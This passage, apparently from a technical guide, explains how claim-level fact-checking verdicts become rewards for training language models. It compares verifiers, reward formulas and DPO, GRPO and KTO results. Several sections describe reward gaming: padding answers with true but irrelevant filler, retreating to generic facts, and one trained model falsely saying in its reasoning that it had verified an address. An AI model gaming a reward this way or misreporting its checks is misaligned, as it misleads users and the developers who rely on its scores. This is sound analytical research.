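On questions about common misconceptions, where the bad answers were false, splitting the candidate answer into claims was at least as accurate as judging it whole for all four models tested. It did much worse on ambiguous questions, where the weaker answers were true but covered only half of the reference. GPT-4.1 was right 56.5 per cent of the time when it split the candidate, 72 per cent when it judged the whole answer and 93 per cent when it split the reference. When it split the candidate, it recognised only 16 per cent of the incomplete answers, because a list of an answer's claims does not include what the answer left out.

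The ranking depends on whether an incomplete answer counts as wrong. Zhang relabelled 60 of the candidates by hand and accepted nine true but incomplete ones as supported. Under those labels, splitting the candidate beat judging it whole, but only by one or two answers. The complete answers in the main test were also exact copies of the reference, which made them unusually easy to recognise.

A claim-level reward works like Zhang's first version, so it can catch the wrong bus figure but not a missing one. If the advisor deleted the sentence about buses, seven of the remaining eight claims would have support. The score would be 88 per cent, almost the same as the 89 per cent for correcting the figure, even though the mayor would lose a fact that the decision depends on. Splitting a reference answer into claims would catch the omission, but for advice someone would first have to write a reference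 that covers what a good answer must mention.

### Claims that need several documents

A search snippet can confirm a date or a price, but many claims in a policy report summarise several studies or depend on a detail deep inside one. To study this harder kind of checking, Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among the rest. Most of the hidden claims were real sentences that the team had altered to introduce an error. The specialists got only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims right.

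The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively stronger AI checkers, and revised their own verdicts where the evidence persuaded them. After the last round, 90.9 per cent of their verdicts were correct. In 2.8 per cent of the final decisions, a specialist had dropped a correct answer because of a checker's mistake. People seem to be much better at judging evidence a tool has gathered than at finding it all themselves. Human labels collected in a single pass are therefore a weak standard for testing a verifier on difficult claims.

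With the revised labels, the team compared several checkers on 621 claims, merging "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one verdict. The versions described here all used GPT-4.1. FIRE decides after each search whether to answer or search again. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the team adapted to verify claims. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own tool, retrieves whole documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about each.

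| Checker | Verdicts right | True claims it recognised | "Supported" verdicts that were right | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |

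About 60 per cent of the test claims were supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored higher than all three snippet tools. Those tools tend to return "unsupported" when a search finds nothing useful. As a result, SAFE rejected about 60 per cent of the true claims, and in training that would teach an advisor to avoid the kind of synthesis that clients pay for. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted claims when the evidence was merely on the same topic.

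DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because two of the three AI checkers whose evidence the specialists reviewed were versions of it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may therefore be biased towards its approach. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims that they did not build, DeepFact-Eval's verdicts matched 84.6 per cent of the labels.

Its price is a bigger problem for training. One pass through the training prompts described earlier produces about 16,000 answers. At 23 claims per answer, checking every claim would cost about $427,000, or $77,000 if the claims were checked in groups of ten. A developer could use a cheap checker for most claims and the expensive one for the few that matter most to the decision, such as the bus figure.

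### Why a verifier gets claims wrong

A wrong verdict can come from a failed search or from misreading good evidence, and the two need different fixes. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by checking the same 293 claims twice with one small open model. In the first check, the model searched tiny collections built from the right evidence. Of the 228 claims that had necessary evidence, a single search retrieved all of it for 226. Even so, the model got only 65 to 81 per cent of the verdicts right, depending on the set of claims.

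In this easy condition, the system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and the model had the full evidence for 33 of them. Sometimes the model was too cautious. In other cases, a safety rule meant to block poorly supported verdicts overturned a firm one. For the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions, the model found the right sentence and reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, the safety rule changed it to "not enough information".

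When the model searched all of Wikipedia, or thousands of archived web pages, accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 points. More elaborate search procedures, which let the model plan questions and search again, did not recover the loss. In the easy condition, these procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. A developer who sees a poor verdict should therefore check what the verifier retrieved before adding more searches.

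Verdicts can also vary without any change in the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues sent the model identical requests with fixed settings, and 20 of 293 verdicts changed. If these changes are independent, nearly half of answers with nine claims would get at least one different verdict on a second check, and each change could move the answer's score by 11 points. Some of the team's repeated runs matched exactly, so the rate depends on the setup.

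A verifier may also give a verdict when it lacks the evidence for one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested models on 300 claims without the relevant evidence, supplying only passages written for other claims. A small model still gave a firm verdict on 43 claims, and a larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts were correct and matched what the same model had said when it had the evidence, which suggests that it was relying on what it remembered from training. Relying on memory may do little harm with famous facts, but a model has little to remember about a local bus service and may fall back on what sounds plausible.

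These problems get worse when sources cover a subject sparsely. Saeed and Razniewski's articles began with one well-known engineer, and each new article covered a subject linked from an earlier one. The share of unresolved claims rose from 4 per cent one link away from the engineer to 43 per cent six links away, while the share of contradicted claims stayed at or below 2 per cent. Advice about a particular city probably resembles the distant articles more than the near ones.

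### Evidence that changes

The evidence a verifier finds may be newer or older than the claim it is checking. Suppose an advisor says the bus operator has room for 6,000, and this becomes true only when the operator buys new vehicles in the autumn. A verifier that searches in the winter will support the claim, even though it was false when the advisor made it. *OpenFC* gives the verifier a cutoff date for the evidence on each claim, which avoids this problem if the search tool can enforce the cutoff. Stored pages have the opposite problem, because a training run that reuses them a year later will reward last year's figures.

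Evidence published after a claim can also make a verifier look better than it is. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier work on a collection of web evidence where most false claims came with pages that revealed the fact checkers' conclusions. A verifier tested on such a collection can copy those conclusions, but they won't be available for new claims.

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking, shortly before publishing their article and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models treated an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real, and all of those corrected themselves once the fact check was online.

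Other errors remained after publication. Two Gemini models kept giving wrong information about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok stopped attributing a made-up remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. A Gemini model linked to fake news articles to support a false claim about King Charles.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had reached the models through developer channels, which differ from the products most people use, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Many of the questions were also about images. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often a verifier for written claims would fail, but such a verifier searches the same web. If it searches before a fact check appears, it may find only pages that repeat the rumour, and it will then reward an answer that repeats it. The same answer may lose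 points a day later, once a fact check is out. Fact-checkers may never cover some local rumours, such as one about a single city's buses.

A developer can reduce the damage by training on questions whose facts have had time to settle and by recording when each piece of evidence appeared. It also helps to count pages that copy the same report as one source, and to leave a claim unresolved if its only support is a few hours old.

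Evidence can also be out of date or apply to a different place. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots gave outdated information as current or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A verifier can make the same mistakes when it checks the advisor's claim that national law allows the council to bring in a charge, because a page about another country's law, or about a law that parliament has since amended, may match the claim's wording almost perfectly. The verifier should therefore compare the claim's place and date with those in the passage before it accepts the match.

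## Turning verdicts into a reward

For the mayor's answer, the verifier returns a list of verdicts: seven claims supported, one contradicted and four unresolved. A training algorithm needs numbers or labels attached to the model's text, so the developer must decide how to combine the verdicts and how much text each one should cover.

A number can cover the whole answer, one sentence, or a single token, the small piece of text (often a word or part of one) that a model produces at each step. All three give a dense reward, but they differ in how precisely they locate a mistake.

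| What each number covers | Feedback on the mayor's answer | What the feedback cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | One number, such as 0.875 | The wrong sentence about buses from the correct sentences around it |
| One sentence | 12 labels | The wrong figure from the rest of its sentence |
| One token | A value for every word, which can be negative at "6,000" and zero elsewhere | Very little, if the software can trace each claim back to the right words |

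### Formulas for the whole answer

In the formulas below, *T* is the number of claims that the software extracts from an answer, and *S* is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. If the software extracts only the eight checkable claims from the mayor's answer, *T* is 8 and *S* is 7.

The simplest formula is factual precision, *S*/*T*, which gives 7/8, or 0.875. It doesn't account for length, so an answer with a single true claim scores 1.

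F1@K, a score that came from the same 2024 work as SAFE, adds a target for length. The designer picks *K*, the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. Recall is then *S*/*K*, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low. While *S* is no larger than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*). With a target of 12, the mayor's answer scores 14/20, or 0.70. Chen and colleagues object that a single target for a whole set of questions is somewhat arbitrary, and they use this reward instead:

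*S*/(*T* + 1) + λ · log(1 + *S*) + μ · *J*

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. *J* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The model as it was before training writes the reference answer and judges between the two. The developers choose the weights λ and μ, and the team's main version uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. An answer that doesn't follow the required format, with the reasoning separate from the final answer, gets −1.

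The last formula is Chen, Asai and colleagues' binary rule from the previous section, which gives a reward of 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise.

The table applies the formulas to several versions of the mayor's answer. It leaves out *J*, and the column with λ = 0.1 uses natural logarithms.

| Version of the answer | *S* | *T* | *S*/*T* | F1@12 | *S*/(*T* + 1) | Same, with λ = 0.1 | Binary rule |
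|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.986 | 0 |
| Bus figure corrected | 8 | 8 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 1.109 | 1 |
| Bus sentence deleted | 7 | 7 | 1.000 | 0.737 | 0.875 | 1.083 | 1 |
| Six true filler claims added | 13 | 14 | 0.929 | 0.963 | 0.867 | 1.131 | 0 |
| One true claim and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.154 | 0.500 | 0.569 | 1 |
| Recommendation reversed | 7 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.986 | 0 |

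### What the formulas pay for

Precision and the binary rule give the same score for correcting the bus figure, deleting it, and deleting everything except one true claim. Training on either doesn't reward a model for finding the right number, and it encourages shorter answers. F1@12 and *S*/(*T* + 1) both score the corrected answer above the one with the figure deleted, but under *S*/(*T* + 1) the gap is only 0.014.

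The gap matters because GRPO compares answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes the first four versions in the table and the reward is *S*/(*T* + 1), which gives an average of 0.852. The original scores 0.074 below the average, so training makes its wording less likely. The other three score above it, the corrected version by 0.037, the shortened one by 0.023 and the padded one by 0.015. The push towards dropping the sentence would therefore be about 60 per cent as strong as the push towards fixing it, and the push towards padding about 40 per cent as strong.

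The formulas also differ in whether they encourage guessing. Suppose the advisor is sure of the other seven claims but has only a 60 per cent chance of getting the bus figure right. Using the values in the table, its expected score for including the figure is:

| Formula | Figure included | Figure left out |
|---|---|---|
| *S*/*T* | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| *S*/(*T* + 1) | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| F1@12 | 0.760 | 0.737 |
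| Binary rule | 0.600 | 1.000 |

Only F1@12 favours the guess. Adding a claim raises *S*/(*T* + 1) on average only if the claim's chance of passing the check exceeds the answer's current score, here 0.875. For F1@12, the chance only has to exceed *S*/(*T* + *K*), here about 0.37, until the answer reaches its target length. A good human advisor would probably include the figure and say how uncertain it was, but no term in these formulas rewards that.

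Filler claims easily raise the score because they almost always pass. Adding six true but useless statements, such as that buses carry passengers, raises *S*/(*T* + 1) from 0.778 to 0.867 even though the mistake remains. Adding ten would raise it to 0.895, above the corrected answer's score. With λ at 0.1, six are enough to outscore the corrected answer, and under F1@12 the padded answer scores far higher than every other version.

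Setting λ to 0 does not remove this incentive. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows that the 1 in the denominator favours longer answers at the same precision. An answer with 7 of 8 claims supported scores 0.778, while one with 70 of 80 supported scores 0.864.

The term *J* is supposed to catch irrelevant padding, but with μ at 0.1 it adds at most 0.1 to the reward. Even if the original answer won the comparison with the reference answer and the padded one lost it, eight fillers would make up for the loss. In a real example from the reproduction study, a model trained with the formula minus its relevance term was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the first term and 0 on relevance. Including the relevance term could have lowered its reward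 only slightly.

The binary rule removes the incentive to pad answers with true statements, since they can't make up for a false one, but it gives much less information about long answers than about short ones. Suppose each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being contradicted, independently of the others. An answer with eight claims then scores 1 about 66 per cent of the time, but an answer with 40 claims does so only 13 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of groups of four such 40-claim answers, all four would score 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, so these groups would provide no training signal, even if one answer had a single error and another had ten.

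### What the formulas do to the recommendation

The recommendation to bring in the charge before the election isn't a checkable claim. If the advisor had told the mayor not to bring in the charge at all, *S* and *T* would be unchanged, and so would every score in the table. Only *J* could change, and only if the judge preferred one recommendation over the reference answer but not the other. That difference would reward the advice a language model prefers, without checking whether the advice is sound.

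Counting the four interpretive claims as unsupported lowers precision to 7/12, or 0.583. Correcting the bus figure then raises it to 0.667, while deleting the four judgements raises it to 0.875, a gain three and a half times as large. This version therefore rewards the advisor for reporting facts without giving advice. Scoring only the other eight claims neither rewards nor penalizes advice, which makes it the safer starting point, because the developer can add a separate reward for judgement without having to overcome a penalty on it.

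### Turning scores into preferences

Early work on factuality didn't score answers during training. It used the verdicts beforehand to build a fixed set of preferences, a set of pairs in which one answer is marked as better than the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains on the pairs. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) − log(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*))])

Here *a* is the preferred answer and *b* the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to π₀. It doesn't depend on the size of the difference between their scores, so a pair scoring 0.88 and 0.86 trains the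 model in the same way as a pair scoring 1 and 0.2.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, called their version of this method FactTune. It has four steps.

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the model, ten for a biography or six for a medical question.
2. Give each answer a FActScore, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.
3. Compare every answer with every other answer to the same prompt, and prefer the one with the higher share. Ten answers give 45 pairs, minus any ties.
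4. Train on the pairs with DPO.

The team also tried a version that needs no reference documents. It turns each claim into a question, asks a language model that question 20 times, and scores the claim by the share of replies that give the most common answer. This measures how consistent the model is, which is useful only if consistent answers tend to be true. The score would be of little use for something like a city's bus capacity, which the model has probably never read about.

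Training with Wikipedia as the source raised the average number of correct claims in a small 2023 model's biographies from 12.2 to 17.1 and cut incorrect claims from 5.2 to 2.0. The version without documents cut errors just as much, but correct claims fell slightly, to 11.3. Ranking by precision could have pushed the model towards one-line answers, but it didn't, probably because all the sampled answers were short paragraphs. The answers became less conversational, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

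*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a general assistant. In an initial test, a model with access to retrieved documents wrote more accurate biographies than the model the team wanted to train. Training the second model to prefer those biographies over its own cut its FActScore from 39.1 to 23.5, while training it on pairs of its own answers raised the score to 41.6. This is probably because the more accurate biographies contained facts the model didn't know, and training on them taught it to state things it could not back up. The team therefore built its factuality pairs only from the model's own answers.

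FLAME uses separate rewards for helpfulness and factuality. A language model first classifies whether a request calls for facts. If it does, FLAME samples several answers and pairs the one with the highest share of supported claims with the one with the lowest. It discards the pair if the two differ by more than half a point on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, so that DPO doesn't train the model to sacrifice helpfulness for accuracy. It adds the remaining pairs to a larger set of answers ranked by helpfulness alone.

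The results below show what a 70-billion-parameter model learned from each kind of pair. The win rate is the share of general requests on which a judge preferred the model to the one trained only on helpfulness.

| Pairs used in training | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Helpfulness only | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
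| Factuality only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |

Training on helpfulness pairs made the model write more, including more errors, while factuality pairs made it write less. With both, the model still made more incorrect claims than before DPO, so a factuality reward can partly go toward offsetting what another reward has encouraged. The full method also changes an earlier training stage, which improved factuality further.

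Lin and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards together, with five times the weight on factuality because its scale is smaller. This increased the number of pairs from 3,315 to 6,340, but the FActScore rose only from 44.9 to 45.1, and the win rate fell from 51.7 to 50.1 per cent. Having a reward for factuality seems to have mattered more than whether it was separate or combined.

FLAME's first step is the weak point for an advisor. It classified one request, about whether the internet's focus on engagement causes most of its problems, as not needing facts. That request is about cause and judgement, much like the mayor's question. If the classifier treated the mayor's question the same way, the verifier's verdicts would never reach the training data, even though the decision depends on how many free places the buses have.

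The two answers in a preference pair should also be similar in length. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out the false parts, so DPO can learn to prefer short answers instead of accurate ones. When Chen and colleagues built pairs for comparison with their online method, they kept only those in which precision differed by more than 0.1 and length by no more than 10 per cent. For the mayor's question, this would rule out pairing the full answer with a single true sentence.

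### Labels for each sentence

A preference between two whole answers favours every sentence in the better one, including its mistakes. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) added labels for single sentences. DPO would need a matching pair for each sentence, and sentences in different answers rarely match up, so *FactAlign* used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a "chosen" or "rejected" label for each piece of text. KTO raises the ratio of a text's current probability to its probability before training if the text is chosen, and lowers it if the text is rejected.

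FactAlign applies KTO to both whole answers and single sentences. It labels an answer as chosen if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence as chosen only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. The method treats each sentence as a continuation of the question and all the sentences before it, so the model learns whether the sentence was a good one to write there. The sentence loss has twice the weight of the answer loss. After training, the model writes new answers, the software checks them, and the process repeats, three times in all.

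Under the answer-level rule, an answer with no errors needs at least 61 claims to pass, so a short, perfectly accurate reply counts as rejected. The rule may also be too lenient on long answers. The recall formula printed in *FactAlign* counts all claims towards the target of 100, while the usual definition counts only supported ones. If the training code follows the printed formula, an answer with 100 claims passes with 61 correct and 39 wrong. Under the usual definition, it would need 76 correct.

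Training under this rule doubled the number of claims per answer from Gemma-2B, a small open model, from 67 to 135, but raised precision only from 77.4 to 79.6 per cent. If those averages hold for a typical answer, it contained about 15 unsupported claims before training and 28 after. The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, which suits a method that rewards detail, but a mayor would not want 135 facts from an advisor. Choosing more of the training labels by precision, and fewer by recall, made the model more precise.

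The sentence labels seem to have helped. After one round of training, precision was 78.4 per cent with them and 73.3 per cent without them. They sometimes made training unstable, and the team thinks this was because labelled sentences were rare in the mixed training data. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* could not fully reproduce the published results, as was also the case with FLAME, for reasons covered in a later section.

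A developer would want the sentence rule to choose seven sentences of the mayor's answer and reject the one about buses. But FactAlign's checker has only two verdicts, supported and not supported, and nothing filters out opinions, so the rule would probably reject the four interpretive sentences too. Training would then make the recommendation less likely simply because Wikipedia does not contain it.

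One possible fix is to check only the sentences that state facts. Lin and colleagues tried this in FLAME, using a language model to pick out those sentences, and the FActScore fell from 45.0 to 42.9. They attribute the drop to an inaccurate classifier. A filter for advice would face harder cases, such as a sentence that combines a fact with a recommendation, so a developer should test it before relying on it for the labels.

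*Mask-DPO* (2025) returns to preference pairs but also uses sentence verdicts in training. Like other methods, it ranks two answers by their share of correct sentences, but during training it ignores the incorrect sentences in the preferred answer and the correct sentences in the rejected one. Suppose the mayor's answer, which has one error, is preferred to an answer with three. Without this masking, DPO would make the wrong bus figure more likely, because it appears in the preferred answer, and would discourage the true sentences in the rejected one. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) builds its preferences at the finer level of individual facts.

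### Credit for each word

GRPO has the same problem as whole-answer preferences. It applies the same advantage, the answer's reward minus the group average, to every token. If the mayor's answer scored above average, training would make the wrong figure, "6,000", more likely along with everything else. Training should eventually make that figure less likely, because answers with it will tend to score lower than answers without it. But this takes many samples, because one claim among 40 has little effect on an answer's reward.

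Reinforcement learning can also give each token its own reward. Huang and Chen mention fine-grained RLHF, an earlier method that uses finer rewards in place of one score for the whole answer. With claim verdicts, the software would trace each claim back to the words that made it, then give those words a positive reward if the evidence supports the claim, a negative one if it contradicts the claim, and zero otherwise. The size of the update at a given token is then

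(sum of the rewards from this token onwards) − (the sum expected at this point)

Developers usually train a second model to predict the expected sum. Suppose each supported claim in the mayor's answer earns +1 and each contradicted claim earns −1. Suppose also that the advice model normally gets nine in ten checkable claims right, so the expected reward for each is 0.8. If the developer counts only rewards within the same sentence, the sentence about buses, which contains the mistake, gets −1 − 0.8 = −1.8, each correct factual sentence gets +0.2, and the four interpretive sentences get 0.

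If the sum runs to the end of the answer, a mistake also lowers the credit given to earlier sentences. At the first sentence, the rewards still to come add up to 6 (seven supported claims minus one contradicted), while the expected sum is 6.4. The true statement about car numbers therefore gets −0.4 for a mistake five sentences later. This penalty is sometimes right, because an early sentence can lead the model into a later error. For a list of separate facts, the shorter horizon makes more sense.

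Finer credit has drawbacks too. Because extractors rewrite claims, the words in a claim often don't match the words in the answer, and a claim about cause may draw on several sentences. Adding up rewards also favours answers with more claims. Six filler claims would double the total for the mayor's answer from 6 to 12, while precision would rise only from 0.875 to 0.929. The developer could give fillers a reward of zero, but would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

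Verifier errors also do more harm with word-level rewards. In the repeated checks described earlier, about 7 per cent of verdicts changed even though nothing else had. A changed verdict moves the precision of an eight-claim answer by an eighth, but it reverses the sign of a word-level reward for the words it concerns. Word-level rewards therefore need a more accurate verifier than an overall score does, and a coarser reward may work better for claims that the verifier often gets wrong.

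The finer method does have one clear advantage for advice. A single score for the whole answer rewards or penalises the recommendation for the accuracy of the facts around it. If answers that favour a congestion charge happen to contain more accurate traffic figures, training will make the model more likely to favour the charge, although nobody has checked that advice. When word-level credit is limited to each sentence, the recommendation gets zero, and the accuracy of the traffic figures has no direct effect on it.

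## Training a model on the reward

Chen and colleagues at Meta have published the fullest account of a training run that used claim checks as the reward. They gave each answer a single score, using their formula for precision, detail and relevance, and updated the model with GRPO. Almost all the results in this section come from teams testing their own methods, sometimes against rival methods they reran, and most rely on automatic checkers. The next section covers tests by outsiders.

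### From prompts to a finished model

The run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The team wanted the model to reason before answering because models trained to reason about mathematics and code were worse at facts. Across six sets of questions, 55.0 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's claims were supported, compared with 44.7 per cent for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

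The run went as follows.

1. **Questions.** Another model, Llama 4, wrote 7,000 questions. The team kept 3,000 for a supervised stage and 4,000 for reinforcement learning.
2. **Supervised stage.** The starting model wrote ten answers to each of the 3,000 questions. VeriScore checked them all, and the model trained on the answer with the highest factual precision.
3. **Writing.** In the online stage, the model writes four answers to a question. Each has a passage of reasoning followed by a final answer.
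4. **Scoring.** The software checks the claims in the final answer, and the formula turns the verdicts into a reward.
5. **Updating.** GRPO adjusts the model, which then answers the next question, until it has seen all 4,000 once.

To get training questions, the team first asked a language model to pick fact-seeking ones out of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, but the selection was poor. The team then showed Llama 4 examples of real requests and of factual questions, and asked for new questions that resembled both. The new questions include how credit card interest works and how two types of television screen differ. None of the eight samples in the paper asks for a recommendation, so the run is evidence about explaining things, which is only part of an advisor's job.

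The supervised stage teaches the model where to put its reasoning and its answer. The team found that it also made the later stage more stable. It shortened the answers too, since the most precise of ten answers is often a short one.

The reward covers only the model's answer, not its reasoning. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests checking the reasoning too. This helped when the model answered from a supplied document but hurt on open questions, perhaps because the checker treated tentative thoughts as false claims. But when the reasoning isn't checked, the model can make false claims there. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, Meta's trained model gave the address in its reasoning and added, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before." The model had no search tool and hadn't verified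 the address, which then appeared twice in its answer.

Scoring was the bottleneck. Checking 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 days at two minutes each, but about 22 hours at five seconds each. Meta's version of VeriScore reached the faster speed without changing the method much. It sends all the sentences to the extractor together, runs the searches at the same time and then judges all the claims in parallel. This speed required 32 graphics processors for the checker, as many as the training itself used, and another eight were used to generate the answers.

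Meta decided in advance to train for one pass through the questions. Chen, Asai and colleagues, who trained with the binary reward, tested saved copies of the model along the way and stopped if one had lost more than 10 per cent on any of ten general tests. This kind of rule is safer for a model that gives advice, because the reward can keep rising while the advice gets worse, but the tests would have to include advice. Stopping too early is also a risk. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained on trivia questions, the share of wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 updates as the model learned to keep quiet, while the share of right answers barely moved until later.

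### What Meta's run achieved

The table gives averages over the six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, so 50 per cent is a draw.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After the supervised stage | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
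| Supervised stage, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised stage, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Precision rose by 23.1 points and the detail level by 23 per cent. The supervised stage produced nearly half of the gain in precision but reduced the number of supported claims by 6 per answer. The online stage then raised that number above its original level.

Online training with GRPO matched DPO on precision and beat it on win rate. But the two differed in what they were trained on as well as in method. The team chose the DPO pairs by precision, while the GRPO reward also included a term for relevance. Some of DPO's lower win rate may therefore come from how its pairs were chosen.

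The final model still made about 11 unsupported claims per answer, and results varied by subject. Precision on biographies rose from 25.9 to 47.1 per cent, so more than half of the trained model's biographical claims still lacked support.

In the Bellevue example, the starting model invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits, and it described the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist. The trained model left out all three errors. It also wrote that the hospital's location made it "easily accessible to a large population", which doesn't lower its precision but gives the reader very little information.

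To reduce the risk of a misleading result, Chen and colleagues used a faster checker for training and the original VeriScore, which runs on different models, for the final test. They also used the small starting model as the judge in training and GPT-4o as the judge in the test. But both checkers follow the same procedure, no human checked the answers, and the team acknowledges that the model may have adapted to the procedure's quirks.

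### What each part of the reward did

The team also trained versions of the model with different weights on detail (λ) and relevance (μ).

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
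| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Precision with a detail bonus is the best reward in the table on facts alone, with the highest precision and more supported claims than any version except the one with ten times the weight on detail. Yet GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's only 36.9 per cent of the time. The team looked at the answers and found that they had filled up with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

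In an early experiment, for example, the team asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts about the subject. The answer scored well on both precision and detail.

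General facts are more likely to pass a fact check than specific ones, which is why the detail bonus could raise precision as well. A model giving advice could also score well by stating general facts. If a mayor asked whether the city should bring in a congestion charge, the model could explain what congestion charges are, how cameras read number plates and which gases come out of exhaust pipes. Nearly every claim would pass, but the mayor would learn nothing about the city.

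At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims increases the bonus by only about 0.002. Perhaps such a small bonus is enough, because the safer general statements also score better on precision. Part of the difference may also be chance, since the team reports one figure for each setting and no range over repeated runs. I trust the direction of these results more than the exact gaps.

The relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5 to 54.4 per cent and lowered precision by 1.6 points. This is better than the worked examples in the previous section might suggest, since eight filler claims were enough to cancel the term there. The four answers in a group probably differ little in precision most of the time, so a bonus of 0.1 can decide which one scores highest. Even with the term, the win rate fell below 50 per cent again once the weight on detail reached 0.1.

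### The case for an all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues think the problem starts with partial credit. Under a continuous reward, an answer can score slightly higher by adding a safe generality or by phrasing claims to suit the extractor, and training will reinforce these habits. Their binary reward is 1 for an answer without contradictions and 0 otherwise, so padding doesn't increase it.

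They see two further advantages in the binary reward. If a search returns only irrelevant pages, every answer to that question scores 1, so the failed search does not affect what the model learns. A continuous reward would give the lowest score to whichever answer contained the most claims that the pages did not mention. The binary reward also gives full marks to "I don't know". After training, the larger of the team's two models declined to answer 55 per cent of a set of questions about obscure facts, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22 to 40 per cent. When the prompt forced it to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten anything.

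The table shows the results for that model, Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a test of general helpfulness in which a language model acts as judge.

| Measure | Before training | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Incorrect claims on WildHallucination, a second set of long answers | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
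| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The binary reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.4 per cent, and the continuous reward lowered it by 22.8 per cent. Their factual accuracy differed by 6 points on biographies and by almost nothing on the second set. The evidence for a difference between the two rewards is therefore stronger for side effects than for factual accuracy.

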